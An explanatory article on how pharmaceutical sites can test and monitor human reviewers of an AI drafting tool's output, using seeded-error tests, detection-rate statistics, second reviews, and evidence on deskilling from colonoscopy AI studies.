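Glass particles look the same from year to year. Shabushnig gives kits an expiry date, typically after one year, which a company can extend after checking them. But a kit of documents, like the failure library, can become obsolete as soon as the model changes.

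If only four of ten experienced engineers find an error, it belongs in the grey zone, and failing the other six won't help much. The site needs another control for it, such as a fixed rule or a required check of the maintenance log. The site should still report how often reviewers miss such errors, because if it only removed them from the test, every reviewer could pass while the errors kept reaching the quality unit.

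### A test with seeded errors

Seeded errors are known errors that a company places among review items to check whether reviewers find them. For the drafting tool, each item could be one section of a draft, with the relevant records and the request that produced it. The following test takes just under eight hours at about four minutes an item, and the site could spread it over two days.

| Items | Number | Right response | Detection rate that a perfect score supports |
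| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct sections | 87 | Accept | Not applicable |
| Sections that leave out a fact | 8 | Add the fact | 69% |
| Sections with an invented statement | 8 | Remove it | 69% |
| Sections with a wrong time or category | 7 | Correct it | 65% |
| Output outside the intended use | 6 | Refuse it | 61% |

A quarter of the items are wrong, the highest proportion that Posset and colleagues consider sound. Some of the output should be accurate but outside the intended use, such as a faultless translation from Polish, and the reviewer still has to refuse it.

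The last column gives the lowest true detection rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence, by the same reasoning that required about 300 cracked vials to rule out a 1% miss rate. For a perfect score on n errors, it is

lowest plausible rate = 0.05^(1/n)

A few results are useful to know:

| Errors found | Apparent rate | Rate that the result supports with 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
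| 18 of 20 | 90% | 72% |
| 29 of 29 | 100% | 90% |
| 45 of 46 | 98% | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 100% | 95% |

Someone who misses more than a quarter of all errors could, with some luck, find 18 of 20.

A perfect score on the whole test supports a rate of 90% only for this mix of errors. If most of the tool's real errors are omissions, the eight omissions in the test matter more than the other 21 errors, and finding all eight supports a rate of only 69%. To show 90% for omissions, the reviewer would have to find 29 of 29. Slides from PDA (2024), an association for makers of sterile medicines, likewise recommend separate acceptance criteria for each class of defect.

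The reviewer also has to identify the actual error. If she rejects a section because she dislikes its wording but overlooks an invented air-monitoring result in it, that counts as a miss. The test needs a limit on false rejections too. With 87 correct sections, up to three false rejections support the claim that her false-rejection rate is below 10%. The miss rate and the false-rejection rate together give d', which measures how well she tells wrong output from correct output.

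The pass mark would fail many good reviewers. A reviewer who detects 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of finding all 29. The site could use 61 errors and allow two misses, which also supports a detection rate of 90%, but the same reviewer would still pass only about 41% of the time. A site that can't fail so many good reviewers may prefer to accept weaker evidence from the test and add results from live work.

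Retakes make a perfect score weaker evidence. A reviewer with a true rate of 90% has a 4.7% chance of a perfect score on one attempt (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), but about a 13% chance of getting at least one in three attempts. Vial inspectors have to pass three times in a row, which is much stricter than passing once in three tries. The site should keep the results of every attempt.

These figures are valid only if the seeded errors resemble the errors the tool really makes. A trainer who invents errors will probably choose ones he would have noticed himself. Errors from the failure library are better, because they include some that reviewers had approved.

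### False threats in airport X-ray images

Even a good test can't show how people work when they aren't being tested. Vial test kits contain about 10% defective units, but PharmTech's *Improving Visual Inspection Practices* quotes Shabushnig as saying that typical rejection rates in production are 1% to 2%. Because people tend to miss more defects when defects are rare (the low-prevalence effect), an inspector may find a smaller share of them on the line than in the kit.

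Airports deal with this by testing screeners as they work. In threat image projection, software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. This shows screeners threats more often, gives them regular feedback and measures how many they find. Based on an EU regulation, many airports require screeners whose hit rate is too low to take remedial training and pass an image test before they return to screening.

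Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where screeners found 88% of the projected threats. They had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. After correction for how the images were sampled, 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Images looked unrealistic in 65% of cases when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% when it was in a bag.

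Unrealistic images may be easier to spot, which would inflate the hit rate. If the screeners had caught every unrealistic image, they would have found only (88 − 34) / 66, or about 82%, of the realistic ones. Screeners might also learn to look for signs of projection instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the method serves its purpose, since two thirds of the images looked realistic.

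If a trainer seeds a draft with an invented sentence, reviewers may recognise the trainer's style. The seeded sentence should come from the tool itself, in the usual format.

### Seeding errors without contaminating GxP records

A company should use complete fictional cases to test whether processors notice errors. It must not put a false date into a real patient's case. If the processor missed it, the safety database would contain data that the company had falsified. Even if she caught it, the test might have delayed an urgent report.

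It could do this in five steps:

1. The quality unit approves the procedure, and someone outside the review team keeps the list of seeded cases.
2. That person builds each case from a closed one, with new personal details and an error that the tool really made. The case gets a reserved number that the live database won't accept.
3. The case appears in the normal queue and on the normal screen. When the processor submits it, the software moves it to a separate store and tells her whether she found the error.
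4. The software blocks any message about the case, so that no real doctor gets a question about a patient who doesn't exist.
5. At the end of each day, someone checks that every seeded case has reached the separate store. If one is missing, the company opens a deviation and looks for it.

The company has to test this software before using it, like any other system that could affect GxP records. It should also tell processors that seeding takes place, though not when.

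Processors in the case-intake pilot handled about 14 cases a day, so one seeded case a week would take up 1.4% of a processor's time. She would review 29 seeded cases in about seven months. The company could show an inspector her results as they accumulate, but it would be quite late to notice a sudden decline.

Deviation reports are harder to seed. Staff know whether the filling line stopped last night, so they would recognise a fictional stoppage. A site could use old files from another site, but reviewers may realise that these are tests. Rechecking a sample of approved reports is more practical.

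### What override rates, edit rates and review times show

Most systems automatically record how often reviewers override the tool, how much they edit and how long they take. These figures are easy to misread. For example, a low override rate can mean that the tool is good or that reviewers are not paying attention.

Suppose reviewers at two sites each process 1,000 classifications and override 20 of them, always correctly.

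| | Site A | Site B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong classifications | 22 | 80 |
| Errors that reviewers caught | 20 | 20 |
| Errors left among the 980 accepted | 2 | 60 |
| Errors expected in a sample of 200 accepted | 0.4 | 12 |

The two sites have identical override rates, although reviewers catch 91% of the errors at site A and 25% at site B. Only an independent second review of a sample can tell the two sites apart. The second reviewer has to work from the source records without seeing the tool's answer or the first reviewer's decision. Makers of injectables already do something similar. After inspecting every unit, they reinspect a sample of the accepted units. If they find too many defects, they investigate and reinspect the batch.

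If the second reviewer finds 12 errors in the sample at site B, the site can estimate that about 59 remain among the 980 accepted classifications. The detection rate is then 20 / (20 + 59), or about 25%, with a plausible range of roughly 17% to 39%, which is clear enough for the site to act on.

Good performance is harder to prove. At site A, the second reviewer will most likely find no errors in 200 accepted classifications. Even then, up to 1.5% of all accepted classifications could be wrong, or about 15 errors, so the result supports a detection rate of only about 58%. To show a higher rate, site A would need a much larger sample or results from seeded errors. The second reviewer will also miss some errors, which makes both sites look better than they are. A sample of the overrides needs a second review too, because some of them may have replaced correct answers.

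The edit rate is ambiguous in the same way as the override rate, even if the site excludes changes of wording. If an engineer used to correct facts in 40% of drafts and now does so in 10%, the tool may have improved or she may be missing more errors. The site needs the second review to find out which.

Review time is more useful for exposing bad reviews than for confirming good ones. If checking a draft against the records takes 15 minutes and a reviewer approves it in 40 seconds, she can't have done the check. But she may not have done it in 20 minutes either, since she could have spent most of that time on something else. A log of which records she opened is somewhat better, because it can show that she approved an air-monitoring result without opening the monitoring record. But if managers set targets for these figures, people will soon learn to open records and leave them on the screen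 without reading them.

### Losing the skill or never acquiring it

A reviewer who passes a test in March may be worse by December, possibly because she now does less of the work herself.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. After the introduction, the examination date determined whether the tool was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

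This could mean that doctors who get used to the tool look less carefully without it. But the two periods also differed in other ways. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex but had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers the missing data important and thinks differences between the patients probably still affected the result.

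In the second period of the same study, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below their earlier rate of 28.4% without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look better in trials than it is because the doctors in the comparison group have lost some skill. The rate may also have been lower because patients in the second period had fewer adenomas.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the task, which isn't necessarily harmful. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their own study as hypothesis-generating.

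A later trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of an AI tool. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
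| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group differed significantly between the first phase and the last, but the result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

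Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. The Polish doctors' situation is closer to that of GxP reviewers, who keep using the tool while judging its output. But neither study measured how well doctors catch the AI's mistakes, so both are only indirect evidence about review.

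With juniors, the worry is that they may never acquire the skill. In an interview with R&D World, Thomas Carganico of the consultancy PQE Group said he wants an expert to validate every AI output, and he fears that the next generation will struggle to become experts if AI does the entry-level work. An engineer learns that an opened barrier matters by writing reports about such events and having a senior colleague send them back. An engineer who has only corrected drafts may recognize the format of a report but not know what it should include.

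The evidence on this is thin and mixed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. An AI that marks a polyp on the screen may teach a trainee what polyps look like, whereas a tool that writes the whole report gives a junior engineer less reason to study the records.

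With a moderate amount of extra work, a site can have people who are able to carry on when the tool fails. It could have juniors write their first 20 reports without the tool, and have every engineer write one report in ten that way. At a site with 240 reports a year, the second rule covers 24 reports. If the tool saves one to four hours per report, as Jaenisch estimated, this rule adds 24 to 96 hours of work a year.

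### The file for an inspector

The company can keep all this in one file for each tool.

| Document | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | The intended use, the current model version, and the outputs that reviewers must refuse |
| Reviewers | Each person's experience with the process, training, signed procedure and quiz result |
| Test | The source of each seeded error, the right answers, who approved them, and how many experienced reviewers found each error |
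| Test results | Detection by type of error, false rejections, and every attempt, including failures |
| Live results | Seeded cases found and missed, with the daily checks that none entered the database |
| Second reviews | Errors among accepted outputs, wrong overrides, and the range for the estimated detection rate |
| Work without the tool | Results from reports that reviewers wrote themselves |
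| Decisions | What the company did after a failed test, a poor sample or a new model version |

The file should state the sample size next to every percentage, since an inspector can't judge a detection rate of 90% without knowing whether it comes from 20 errors or 200. It should also show what the site does when a reviewer fails a test. For example, an engineer finds 26 of 29 seeded errors in March, and all three misses are omissions. A colleague reviews the drafts assigned to her while she practises finding omissions, and in April she finds all 29 errors in a new set. Someone also compares the source records with the 40 reports she has approved since she last passed. Two reports leave out a fact, so the site corrects both and checks whether either affected the release of a batch.
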